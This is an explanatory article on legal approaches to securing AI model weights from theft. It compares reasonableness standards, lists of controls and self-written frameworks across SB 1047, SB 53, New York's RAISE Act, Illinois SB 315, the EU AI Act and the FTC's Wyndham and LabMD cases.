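# Reasonableness standards and lists of required controls in laws on AI model weight security

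## What is a model weight security law, and what are the ways to write one?

A model weight security law requires the developer of an AI model to protect the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, from theft. Lawmakers can require "reasonable" security and leave regulators and courts to decide what that means, or they can list the measures every developer must have, such as encryption or multi-factor login. Some American states instead require developers to publish their own security practices and follow them. Legislatures have faced much the same choice when writing security rules for patient records and chemical plants, and most of the experience with it comes from fields like these.

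### What a thief gets

A large language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a much smaller description of how to combine them. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts its training data well, and the trained model's abilities depend on them. RAND, an American research organisation, estimated in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that the weights of a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the most capable of its day) take up terabytes of storage.

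Producing the weights file costs far more than using it. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. It estimated that running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A thief also needs the architecture, which describes how the numbers in the file fit together. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights because more people inside a company have to know it, one person can memorize it, and a thief may be able to work it out from the weights.

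A stolen copy of a model lacks most of the developer's safeguards. When customers use a model through the developer's servers, the developer can filter their requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. It can do none of this when someone runs a stolen copy on other machines. The copy is still trained to refuse certain requests, but anyone who holds the weights can remove those refusals with further training. The developer also can't get the model back, because deleting one copy leaves the others in place. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French developer Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in early 2024.

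Weights are also a more promising thing to protect than most of a developer's secrets. A company can keep them on a few guarded servers, and a file of several terabytes is hard to move without anyone noticing, provided that someone is looking. The techniques behind a model are different. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, found these spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, where they can leak through a chat at a conference. A law that names particular controls has a better chance with the file than with the know-how. (If a developer has published its weights for anyone to download, of course, there is no longer any point in guarding its own copy.)

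RAND sorted the attackers who might steal model weights into five classes by their resources, from amateurs to the best-funded state operations, and listed 38 ways of getting at weights. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Others require no hacking, such as bribing an employee or getting the attacker's own candidate hired. The 32 experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a serious risk. They agreed much less about what highly resourced states can do, which matters for any law that specifies how capable an attacker the developer must be able to stop.

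### Why a developer may spend too little

Developers might secure their models decently without any law, because they lose a good deal when someone steals one. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), another RAND report, takes this argument seriously. Frontier developers want to protect their intellectual property, many have the money and staff to do it, and several have voluntarily published security commitments.

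A developer may bear only a small part of the harm from the theft of its model. If a criminal uses a stolen model to break into a hospital's network, the hospital and its patients bear the harm. Suppose that a theft would cost the developer $100 million and everyone else $900 million, and that a $5 million security measure would lower the chance of theft by two percentage points. The measure would be worth $20 million to society as a whole but only $2 million to the developer, so the developer would decline it. Economists call the harm that falls on outsiders an externality, and Mitch and colleagues found this reasoning behind American security rules for chemical facilities and nuclear reactors.

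Competition probably makes it worse. Firms racing each other may see security as something that slows them down, and a developer that expects its rivals to skimp has less reason to spend money on it. Mitch and colleagues cite former employees of frontier developers who gave roughly this reason for a lax approach to safety and security.

The estimate of outside harm is the argument's weak point. Mitch and colleagues concede that AI, unlike nuclear energy, has little precedent for a private firm's security lapse seriously damaging society. If the outside harm is $20 million instead of the $900 million above, the measure is worth $2.4 million to everyone together, which is less than it costs. Someone who believes the smaller figure will see no case for requiring the measure, however well a legislature words the law.

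### Four ways to write the duty

A legislature that decides to regulate model weight security can choose from at least four forms of law, which differ mainly in who decides what counts as enough security and when they decide it. The example sentences below are invented.

A **reasonableness standard** is a duty to take reasonable, adequate or appropriate measures, such as "A developer shall take reasonable measures to protect its model weights from unauthorised access." The developer first decides what this requires, and a regulator or court decides later, often after something has gone wrong. What the duty requires is gradually established case by case.

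An **enumerated control** is a specific measure that the law requires: "A developer shall require multi-factor login for every account that can read model weights." The lawmaker decides in advance which measure is needed, and an inspector only has to check whether it is in place. Mitch and colleagues, who call such requirements prescriptive, found them useful where firms resemble one another. The payment card industry's security standard can require particular network controls and tests because shops, payment processors and banks all handle similar data.

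An **outcome-based requirement** specifies a result and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. For example, a law might say, "A developer shall be able to detect and stop any bulk copying of its model weights within one hour." The American programme for high-risk chemical facilities, whose legal authority expired in 2023, set 18 objectives of this kind, including deterring theft, and reviewed each site's plan for meeting them. This flexibility is useful because sites differ. Mitch and colleagues note that a fence makes sense around many chemical sites, but that for a laboratory on an open university campus it is better to control the doors of the building. However, a lawmaker may demand a result nobody can deliver. RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, and that the necessary measures might take about five years to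 develop.

A **self-written framework duty** requires a developer to write, publish and follow its own practices: "A developer shall publish a description of how it secures its model weights, and shall comply with it." The law sets no minimum standard for those practices, so a developer can comply by publishing weak ones and following them. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) discusses a similar legal duty, to keep a policy that matches safety measures to a model's dangerous capabilities. It favours leaving the policy's details to companies at first, since they have most of the expertise and the private information, but with close oversight by regulators. A duty only to publish and follow practices does not include that oversight.

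These forms shade into one another. Here is a duty concerning encryption (scrambling data so that only the holder of a key can read it) at four degrees of detail:

- Protect weights with reasonable measures.
- Encrypt weights appropriately.
- Encrypt weights in storage and in transit, using a method that a recognised standards body has approved.
- Encrypt weights with 256-bit AES (a widely used method), and keep the keys in a dedicated hardware module.

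The second version is partly an enumerated control, because a developer that does not encrypt at all has clearly broken it. It is also partly a reasonableness standard, because somebody must still decide whether the cipher and the way of storing the keys were appropriate. Even the third leaves a technical body to settle the details. Schuett and colleagues treat principles and rules as the ends of a spectrum, and argue that the best point on it can differ between requirements in the same law and change over time. Mitch and colleagues found mixtures in several of the regimes they studied. They also describe "risk-informed" requirements, which scale with the danger that a firm poses or faces. A lawmaker can combine these with any of the forms above, for instance by requiring multi-factor login only from developers whose models pass a capability threshold.

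### Kaplow's argument about rules and standards

Legal scholars debated this choice long before AI model weights existed. *Rules Versus Standards*, by the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992), recast much of the debate as a matter of timing and cost. In Kaplow's terms, a rule's content is set before people act, while a standard's content is set afterwards by whoever judges the act. An enumerated control is therefore a rule, and a reasonableness requirement is a standard. "Standard" here means a general duty, such as reasonable care, and not a technical document of the sort that engineers publish.

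Rules typically cost more to write, because somebody has to study the problem and settle the answer in advance. Standards cost more to apply. Each firm has to work out, or pay a lawyer to work out, what the duty means for its own conduct, and a court has to do the work again when a dispute arises. So the comparison turns on how often the same situation comes up. If a rule costs *R* to write and *r* each time someone applies it, and a standard costs *S* and *s*, then over *n* occasions the rule is cheaper when

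*R* + *nr* < *S* + *ns*, that is, when *n* > (*R* − *S*) / (*s* − *r*).

In a made-up example, a rule costs $10 million to write and $100,000 each time it is applied, while a standard costs $1 million to write and $1 million each time it is applied. Their total costs are equal after ten applications, and the rule is cheaper after that. Drivers and police have to judge how fast is too fast every day, so a numerical speed limit is well worth setting. When situations are rare and unlike one another, much of the effort of writing rules would go into cases that never happen.

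Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a rule whose requirements they can easily find out than a standard whose content is decided only after they have acted. He distinguishes when a law's content is decided from how complex it is. "Encrypt weights" is a simple rule and a forty-page schedule of controls is a complex one, while a judge applying "reasonable" might consider a few facts or hundreds. Anyone who dislikes long checklists may therefore be objecting to complexity rather than to rules.

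At first glance, these considerations favour a general duty for model weights. Only a handful of developers train the most capable models, so *n* seems small. The technology changes fast, so a legislature that wrote detailed rules would incur *R* again each time they went out of date. Schuett and colleagues reach a similar recommendation by different reasoning. They suggest starting mostly with principles and close oversight, building up regulators' expertise, and moving towards rules later. They say this depends on several assumptions, including that many safety practices are still new, that regulators are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed ones, and that frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty. If those assumptions are wrong, they say, it might be better to rely more on rules.

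But the calculation depends on how often the law applies to somebody's conduct, so the number of developers is probably the wrong thing to count. A login requirement applies to every account that can reach the weights. Banks and hospitals face the same login question, so other people have already done much of the work of answering it, which lowers *R*. The case for waiting looks much stronger for measures specific to AI, such as hardware that would let a model answer queries while keeping its weights locked inside, which RAND listed in 2024 as still to be developed. Kaplow's reasoning may well support a rule for logins and a standard for AI-specific measures.

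The simple formula also omits a drawback of having few developers. Courts work out what a standard requires by deciding cases, and a handful of companies will not generate many. The first case might well follow a theft, too late to protect the stolen weights. A developer that bears a tenth of the harm, as in the numerical example above, also has a strong incentive to interpret "reasonable" in its own favour, and it knows its own costs better than any regulator does. Schuett and colleagues say that where a firm's interests diverge this far from the public's, lawmakers should often prescribe specific behaviour or closely supervise how the firm applies the principle.

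Flexible duties can also become outdated. Mitch and colleagues cite an independent review of the chemical facilities programme, which had outcome-based requirements. The review found that the responsible department had not updated its cybersecurity guidance in more than a decade. Even if the wording of an objective lasts, firms still need someone to tell them what meeting it currently involves and to keep that advice up to date.

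### An invented theft

The forms are easier to compare against a single set of facts. The following theft is invented.

A frontier developer keeps the weights of its most capable model in an internal store that a contractor and 400 staff members can read. The contractor's account does not require a hardware key, a small physical device that the user presents when signing in. The developer also does not limit how much data can leave its network. An intruder gets into the contractor's account and copies the weights to machines outside the company. The developer notices the copying after nine days.

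## What do AI laws and bills say about securing weights?

Whether that developer broke the law depends heavily on which text applies. In 2024 the California legislature passed a bill that would have let a court decide whether a login without a hardware key was good enough, but the governor vetoed it. Three states have since enacted laws that mention model weights. Under those laws, a court would mostly look at what the developer had promised to do, so a developer that never promised a hardware key is in a much better position than one that did.

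### SB 1047, phrase by phrase

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), usually called SB 1047, would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing power, and to some expensively modified versions of them. Before starting to train such a model, a developer would have had to "implement reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" to prevent unauthorised access to the model, misuse of it and unsafe changes to it. The protections would also have had to be "appropriate in light of the risks associated with the covered model", including risks from "advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors".

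The bill did not define "reasonable". It did list four considerations for judging whether a developer had exercised reasonable care:

- the quality of its safety and security protocol, a written document that the bill also required
- how faithfully it had implemented and followed that protocol
- whether the protocol, on paper and in practice, was inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers of comparably powerful models
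- how rigorously it had investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risk of critical harm (mass casualties, $500 million of damage from certain kinds of incident, or something of similar gravity)

None of the four considerations was conclusive. The list also concerned "reasonable care", while the security duty concerned reasonable "protections", so a developer's lawyers could have argued that the considerations did not govern security at all. A judge would probably have used them anyway, because there was nothing better to use.

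The comparison with other developers might have mattered most in a case about weights. If every comparable developer required hardware keys, the security of the developer in the hypothetical theft would have looked inferior. If none did, the developer could have called its security comparable, but the Attorney General could still have argued that the whole industry was careless. Developers had to publish their protocols but could redact them for public safety or to protect trade secrets, and they would presumably have redacted how they guard their weights. The Attorney General could demand the full versions, so a developer might have lost a case because its security compared poorly with rivals' practices it could not see.

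The phrase "administrative, technical, and physical" is familiar from American rules on patient records and bank customers' data. Administrative measures include deciding who gets access and screening contractors, technical measures include hardware keys and limits on outgoing data, and physical measures include locked server rooms. The phrase works a little like a list of controls, because a developer with no physical security would clearly fail to comply, but it doesn't specify any measures within each category.

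The clause would have required protections appropriate to the danger of the model. A developer would have had to guard a model that could help someone make a biological weapon more closely than one that could not, even if both had cost the same to train. The clause did not mention the cost of the protections, so a developer who argued that a measure was too expensive would have had to rely on the word "reasonable".

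The reference to advanced persistent threats is harder to interpret. The bill defined these as adversaries with sophisticated expertise and significant resources, such as foreign intelligence services, that use several methods of attack, including hacking, physical intrusion and deception. The clause mentions them as a source of risk, so the more natural reading is that developers would have had to take them into account when choosing protections, but not guarantee to defeat them. If the bill had required developers to stop every such adversary, probably none could have complied, based on RAND's 2024 assessment. The bill did little to specify how strong the protections had to be. It required developers to consider industry best practices and guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, but not to follow either.

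From 2026, each developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the whole section, so the auditor would have had to judge whether the developer's security was reasonable. The Attorney General could also have sued, and a court could have ordered a developer to improve its security before any theft occurred. If a violation caused harm, including theft of property, or created an imminent risk to public safety, the court could have imposed a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for later violations.

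### The complaint about vagueness, and the veto

Opponents of SB 1047 complained that a developer could not know in advance what "reasonable" would require for a technology this new. Supporters replied that negligence law already requires companies to take reasonable care not to cause foreseeable harm, and that courts have long applied that duty to new technologies. The legislature had moved the bill closer to negligence law in August 2024, when it replaced a duty to provide "reasonable assurance" against critical harm with a duty to take "reasonable care".

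Reasonable care was not a new legal concept, but SB 1047 would still have added to existing law. Someone who sues for negligence normally has to show an injury and connect it to the defendant's carelessness, which is difficult when one person stole the model and another used it. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have sued over the poor security itself, before anyone was hurt. The objection was therefore partly justified, because developers would have had to satisfy the Attorney General on a question that few courts had considered.

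The bill also reduced the vagueness by making developers state the requirements in their own protocols objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to check whether they had met them. A developer that wrote "every account that can read weights requires a hardware key" would have turned part of its general duty into a checkable rule, although a court could still have found the rule inadequate.

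In his veto message of 29 September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it did not consider whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting or used sensitive data. He did not cite vagueness. His objections were mainly about which models the bill covered, not whether covered developers should have to secure their weights reasonably, so the veto is weak evidence that such a duty is unworkable.

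### What the states enacted instead

Lawmakers built the later laws around the written protocol, now usually called a framework, and did not bring back the general security duty.

California enacted SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. The text in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, requires a large frontier developer to write, implement, comply with and publish a frontier AI framework (*California SB 53*, 2025). "Large" means the developer and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, and "frontier" again means a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects. The seventh is "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by anyone inside or outside the company.

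The new security clause in SB 53 drops the words "reasonable", "appropriate" and "advanced persistent threats". It is also ambiguous, because SB 53 does not define "unreleased". Customers may use a model through the developer's servers while the weights stay secret. The sensible reading is that such weights are unreleased even though the model has been released, since otherwise the clause would stop applying just when a model came into commercial use.

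New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act changed form between versions. The version the legislature first passed in 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), required a large developer to implement a written safety and security protocol before deploying a model. Under the Act's definition, the protocol had to describe "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" that would appropriately reduce the risk of unauthorised access or misuse leading to critical harm, "including by sophisticated actors". A developer whose document described only weak protections would therefore have broken the law, even if it followed that document carefully.

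The governor signed that version in December 2025, but the legislature replaced it within months. The amendment, printed in January (New York State Senate, 2026), repealed the whole article and substituted one modelled closely on SB 53. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). The new article has the same weights clause as California's and does not require the protections to be reasonable. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier size, so that a first violation can cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

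New York kept two differences from California. A developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, which is stronger wording than California's requirement to describe how it approaches them. New York's law also creates a rulemaking office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That office could probably define how much detail is enough, and the law expressly allows it to consider requiring further publication or reporting. It would have more trouble requiring hardware keys, because its power is to implement the law's provisions, none of which sets a level of security.

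Illinois became the third state with such a law when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The framework duty in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* follows California's almost word for word, including the requirement to comply with the framework, but takes effect on 1 January 2028. The act adds an annual independent audit, starting on the same date. The auditor must be competent in frontier model safety and have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result.

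Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), another law firm's summary, describes the three laws as substantially harmonised and a de facto national compliance standard. For weights, this is true of the subjects a framework must cover, but the laws set no common standard for how good the security has to be.

### A weak framework, honestly followed

Suppose that the developer in the invented theft had published the following about its weights, and that everything in it was true:

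> Only staff and approved contractors may log in to the store of unreleased weights. Each account has a password of at least twelve characters. A security employee reviews the access log once a month.

Its framework covers the other nine subjects just as openly. An intruder obtains the contractor's password and copies the weights. The developer notices nine days later, which is within its monthly schedule.

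California punishes a large frontier developer for failing to publish a compliant document, making a materially false or misleading statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to comply with its own framework. If a developer has published a document on the required subjects, followed it, and made only true statements, an Attorney General who wanted to bring a case over the document would need to argue that it was so poor that it did not comply with the law.

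Two parts of SB 53 could support an argument that a framework offering only password protection for model weights violates the law. First, the framework must describe how the developer approaches incorporating national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", and password-only access to valuable secrets falls well short of common security guidance. But the developer only has to describe an approach, so it could write that it reviews published standards each year and adopts those it considers useful. Second, the law defines a framework as protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Attorney General might argue that three sentences about passwords mitigate nothing. A court could accept this if a framework were close to empty. But that phrase describes a framework's purpose, and reading a minimum level of security into it would be a stretch,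 especially since SB 1047 explicitly set such a level and SB 53 did not.

The published sentences might not be detailed enough for New York's law. The developer could fix this without buying hardware keys, by adding several pages on how it issues the passwords and who reads the log.

In Illinois, an auditor would review these arrangements starting in 2028. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the section, describe any material deviations, and assess its internal controls in detail. In this case, the auditor would find that the passwords were long enough and the monthly reviews had taken place. A conscientious auditor could still criticize the arrangements in the assessment of internal controls, and the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. But a critical report would not make the weak framework unlawful.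 An audit under SB 1047 would have been harder, because the section to audit included the duty of reasonable protection.

Honestly following a weak framework probably doesn't violate any of the three enacted laws as worded, but it would very likely have violated SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act.

A developer might not have to report the theft of its weights. In all three enacted laws, the theft of weights is by itself a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. A theft that has not yet hurt anyone does not count, although early notice is most useful then. Under SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, a developer would have had to report a theft within 72 hours if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

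Under the framework laws, a developer's security obligations depend partly on how it words its own framework. A developer that promises "appropriate" security has in effect accepted a reasonableness standard, since the Attorney General can argue that its security was not appropriate and that it therefore broke its framework. Promising only a narrow control, such as twelve-character passwords, commits it to very little. Each additional specific commitment gives the developer another way to break the law, so a cautious lawyer may well advise it to promise less security than it actually practices.

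Still, the laws have some effect. The California legislature found that the major developers had already been publishing frameworks voluntarily, and SB 53 makes the promises in such frameworks enforceable. A developer can still weaken its framework, but it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days. Journalists, customers and rivals may notice, though they may not see much of the part about weights, because developers can redact what is necessary to protect their cybersecurity. From 2028, the Illinois audit will require somebody outside the company to read the unredacted version every year, which may be the audit's most useful feature. Employees who work on serious incidents can also report a specific and substantial danger to public safety to the Attorney General in California or Illinois, even if their employer has broken no law.

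The size of the penalties also affects whether a security measure is worth its cost to the developer. The $5 million measure in the earlier example lowers the chance of a theft by two percentage points, which is worth only $2 million to the developer. Suppose that the model cost $1 billion in computing power to train, and that the Attorney General wins the maximum first penalty after any theft but never sues unless there is a theft. Under SB 1047 that penalty was $100 million, so the lower chance of paying it would have added $2 million to the measure's value, for a total of $4 million, still less than the measure cost. Under SB 53 the maximum is $1 million, so the added value is $20,000, and only if the developer had promised the measure in its framework. These results would change if a court counted many violations in one case. SB 53 does not define a single violation, so a court could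 count 400 accounts without a promised hardware key as one violation or as 400.

### The European Union's "adequate level"

Article 55(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk, broadly one of the most capable models, to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. This general duty is in effect a reasonableness standard. A provider that faithfully followed a weak framework would still be in breach if the European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, found the protection inadequate and the EU's courts agreed.

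The article does not mention weights, but recital 115, in the Act's explanatory introduction, suggests securing them, along with algorithms, servers and data. It lists model theft and unauthorised release among the dangers. A recital helps to interpret a duty but does not create one. Providers that want more certainty can follow the EU's Code of Practice, which turns the duty into more specific commitments.

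Article 55 is shorter than SB 1047, and vaguer in that it does not list considerations, compare developers, or identify an attacker the provider should have in mind. The Commission can enforce it with a larger fine, of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Federal bills

Congress has not yet passed a comparable law, but several proposals appeared in the summer of 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, dates three of them to within about a week in early June: an executive order on AI innovation and security, an OpenAI blueprint for a federal framework, and a bipartisan draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan called the Great American AI Act.

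The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sponsored by Obernolte, followed in July. Its text of 22 July had no bill number yet. It takes the framework duty from the states, including the words "write, implement, comply with", and its weights clause covers "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". The word "nonpublic" removes the doubt over "unreleased", because a model's weights are plainly not public if customers can reach it only through the developer's servers. The bill also counts any unauthorised access to weights, or copying of them out of the company, as a critical safety incident, even if no one is hurt.

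A larger difference is that the bill would let a regulator set minimum requirements. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to issue regulations on what frameworks must contain, and would review them every year. The regulations would have to address every subject on the bill's list, including weight security. The bill is less clear about how far they could go. "Minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks" could mean a minimum level of security, in which case the three sentences about passwords might become unlawful. It could also mean only that each framework must contain certain information. The bill also does not specify whether the regulations should list controls, require outcomes or use general adjectives such as "adequate".

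It would also require two kinds of outside review. A large frontier developer, defined as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would need an annual audit of whether it follows its framework, much as in Illinois. For developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, a licensed verification organisation would also assess whether the framework and the developer's practices are adequate. The organisation could lose its licence if models it had verified fell short, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This would give it a reason to be strict, which a reviewer chosen and paid by the developer might otherwise lack.

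Adequacy here means "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", a phrase whose definition is lenient for very useful models. Mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. For example, a hypothetical model might have expected benefits of $50 billion and an expected catastrophic loss from theft of $2 billion. A $5 million measure that halved that loss would save $1 billion. But the developer could omit it and still satisfy the definition, because the benefits already far exceed the risk. A test that weighed the benefit of each extra measure against its cost would require this one.

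The bill would also affect state laws and let state attorneys general opt in to receive certain federal reports and referrals. Under Illinois's SB 315, a developer counts as complying to the extent that it meets designated federal requirements, provided that these include equivalent incident reporting and independent audits. The executive branch may oppose the state laws before any federal law passes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that an executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", and that the California and New York laws could be prime targets. The White House has also called for federal law to override state laws on AI development. If Congress did so without setting minimum requirements, developers would no longer be legally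 required even to keep their own promises.

### The texts that legislatures have passed

| Text | Legal form of the security duty | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Reasonableness standard, with a self-written protocol | Attorney General | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Self-written framework duty | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
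| New York RAISE Act, as first passed | Self-written protocol that must describe reasonable protections | Attorney General | $10 million, then $30 million | Signed December 2025, replaced March 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Self-written framework duty, with a description "in detail" | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Self-written framework duty, with an annual compliance audit | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million | Signed July 2026; framework and audit duties begin January 2028 |
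| EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(d) | Reasonableness standard ("adequate level") | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duty applies since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

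## How has the Federal Trade Commission given "reasonable" security its content?

Congress has never passed a general data-security law, but most American companies have had to take reasonable security measures for about twenty years. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency for consumer protection and competition, derives this duty from Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, a 1914 statute that does not mention computers. The FTC has worked out the duty's requirements case by case, mostly in settlements with individual companies.

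### The unfairness test

The original Act banned "unfair methods of competition". Congress considered listing the banned practices but decided against it because, as a Senate committee explained, even if the law named twenty, "it would be quite possible to invent others". In 1938 Congress extended the ban to "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", which let the FTC act when a company harmed consumers, not only when it harmed competitors. The Third Circuit, in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), traced this history before deciding how the Act applies to hacked companies.

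"Unfair" remained a loose term until the FTC stretched it too far. In the 1970s the agency tried to use it to restrict advertising to children, and Congress responded by withholding its funding for several days. The FTC then narrowed its test in a 1980 letter to two senators, and Congress wrote the narrower test into the Act in 1994. The agency can now call a practice unfair only if all of these are true:

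- The practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
- Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

If a shop stores its customers' card numbers without encryption and thieves copy them, the customers may lose money. They cannot avoid this, because they cannot inspect the shop's network before paying. The shop saves little by leaving out encryption, so there is little benefit to weigh against the loss. The FTC began bringing cases of this kind in 2005. By August 2015 it had brought more than 50 actions over inadequate security, according to *Third Circuit Green Lights FTC Data Security Authority* (2015), a law firm's alert.

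The FTC often charges a company with deception as well as unfairness. The deception charge depends on what the company told its customers, and it works much like the states' framework laws for AI developers. Only the unfairness charge works as a reasonableness standard, because it applies even to a company that promised nothing.

### Wyndham and fair notice

Wyndham, a hotel company, ran a network that connected its data centre to the computers of about 90 hotels. Hackers broke in three times. In April 2008 they got into one hotel's network, guessed passwords until they had an administrator's account, and took unencrypted data on more than 500,000 accounts. They returned in March 2009, and Wyndham failed to notice for two months, until customers complained about fraudulent charges. They broke in again late that year, and Wyndham found out from a credit card company. The FTC counted more than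 619,000 affected consumers and at least $10.6 million in fraud.

The FTC sued Wyndham in 2012, alleging that it let hotels store card numbers in readable text and connect servers that still had their factory passwords. At one hotel the user name and password were both "micros", after the company that made the software. Wyndham allegedly had no firewalls between the hotels, its own network and the internet, placed too few limits on outside vendors' access, and did not check for malware that hackers had already used against it.

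Wyndham replied that the FTC had never told companies which security practices the law required. It argued that it therefore lacked fair notice, the constitutional requirement that a party be able to know what the law demands before the government penalises it.

When a court defers to an agency's interpretation of a law, companies are entitled to know that interpretation with "ascertainable certainty", because an agency may choose any reasonable reading and is harder to predict than a court. But Wyndham had argued seven times that no FTC interpretation deserved deference. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, therefore had to interpret Section 5 for itself, and Wyndham was entitled only to fair notice of what the statute meant. A civil law that regulates business fails this easier test only if it is "so vague as to be no rule or standard at all".

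The court held that Section 5 gave Wyndham fair notice, which requires only that a company can reasonably foresee that a court could find its conduct unlawful. It read the unfairness test as a cost-benefit analysis that weighs the likelihood and size of the harm at a given level of security against what consumers would pay for stronger security. The court acknowledged that some cases would be close, but said that this does not deprive companies of fair notice. It did not consider Wyndham's case close. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had no firewall at all at critical points in its network, rather than a weak one, and by the second break-in the company should have known that its security might fail the test.

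The ruling is the best-known decision on the FTC's security standard, but it came before any trial. The court therefore assumed that the FTC's allegations were true and did not decide whether Wyndham's security was actually unfair. Wyndham settled a few months later.

Its reasoning may matter more now than in 2015, because the Supreme Court ended deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). The easier notice test should therefore now apply to most regulatory statutes. A law that required "reasonable" protection for model weights would probably survive a challenge from a developer that had omitted some basic protection. A developer would have a better argument if it had decent defences and an intelligence service had beaten them.

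### LabMD and the unenforceable order

LabMD was a small cancer-testing laboratory. In 2005 someone, probably the billing manager, installed LimeWire, a program for sharing music files, on the billing manager's computer, against company policy. The program exposed a 1,718-page file with the names, Social Security numbers and test codes of 9,300 people. Tiversa, a security company, downloaded the file in 2008 and tried to sell LabMD its services, falsely claiming that other people were searching for the file and copying it. LabMD refused, and Tiversa later arranged for the file to reach the FTC.

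The FTC brought a complaint against LabMD in 2013. An administrative law judge, who hears the agency's cases first, dismissed it because the FTC had not proved that anyone had suffered substantial injury or was likely to. The commissioners reversed the dismissal in 2016 and ordered LabMD, which had by then stopped operating, to maintain an information security program "reasonably designed" to protect personal information.

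The Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, threw out the order. In *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n*, Judge Tjoflat (2018) explained why by imagining an attempt to enforce it. Suppose the FTC tells a court that LabMD has disobeyed the order because its security program lacks some measure, *x*. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable program does not need *x*, and the FTC's equally qualified expert disagrees. The order does not mention *x*, so the judge has no basis for choosing between them, and the FTC cannot prove disobedience by the "clear and convincing" evidence that contempt of court requires. If the judge orders LabMD to add *x* anyway, the judge has rewritten the order at a hearing meant only to enforce it. The FTC could then return to ask for *y* and *z*, and the court would end up managing the company's security.

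The court also described an order it would probably have enforced, one requiring LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorised programs.

This decision is compatible with *Wyndham*. A statute can impose a general duty, but an order enforcing that duty must give specific instructions before a court can punish a company for disobeying it. The reasoning is open to challenge, because courts choose between experts on reasonable care in ordinary negligence trials. But contempt requires stronger proof, and violating an FTC order could at that time cost up to $41,484 a day.

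The Eleventh Circuit covers only Alabama, Florida and Georgia. But a company can challenge an FTC order in any circuit where it does business, so most national companies could take their case there.

The court assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's poor security was an unfair practice. As Sullivan & Cromwell's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates FTC Cease and Desist Order* points out, it avoided deciding whether the FTC can act when consumers have suffered no tangible harm. It also did not address LabMD's complaint about fair notice.

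### How the cases add up

The FTC has not issued a general list of the security measures that Section 5 requires, so companies have to infer them from its complaints, settlements and guidance.

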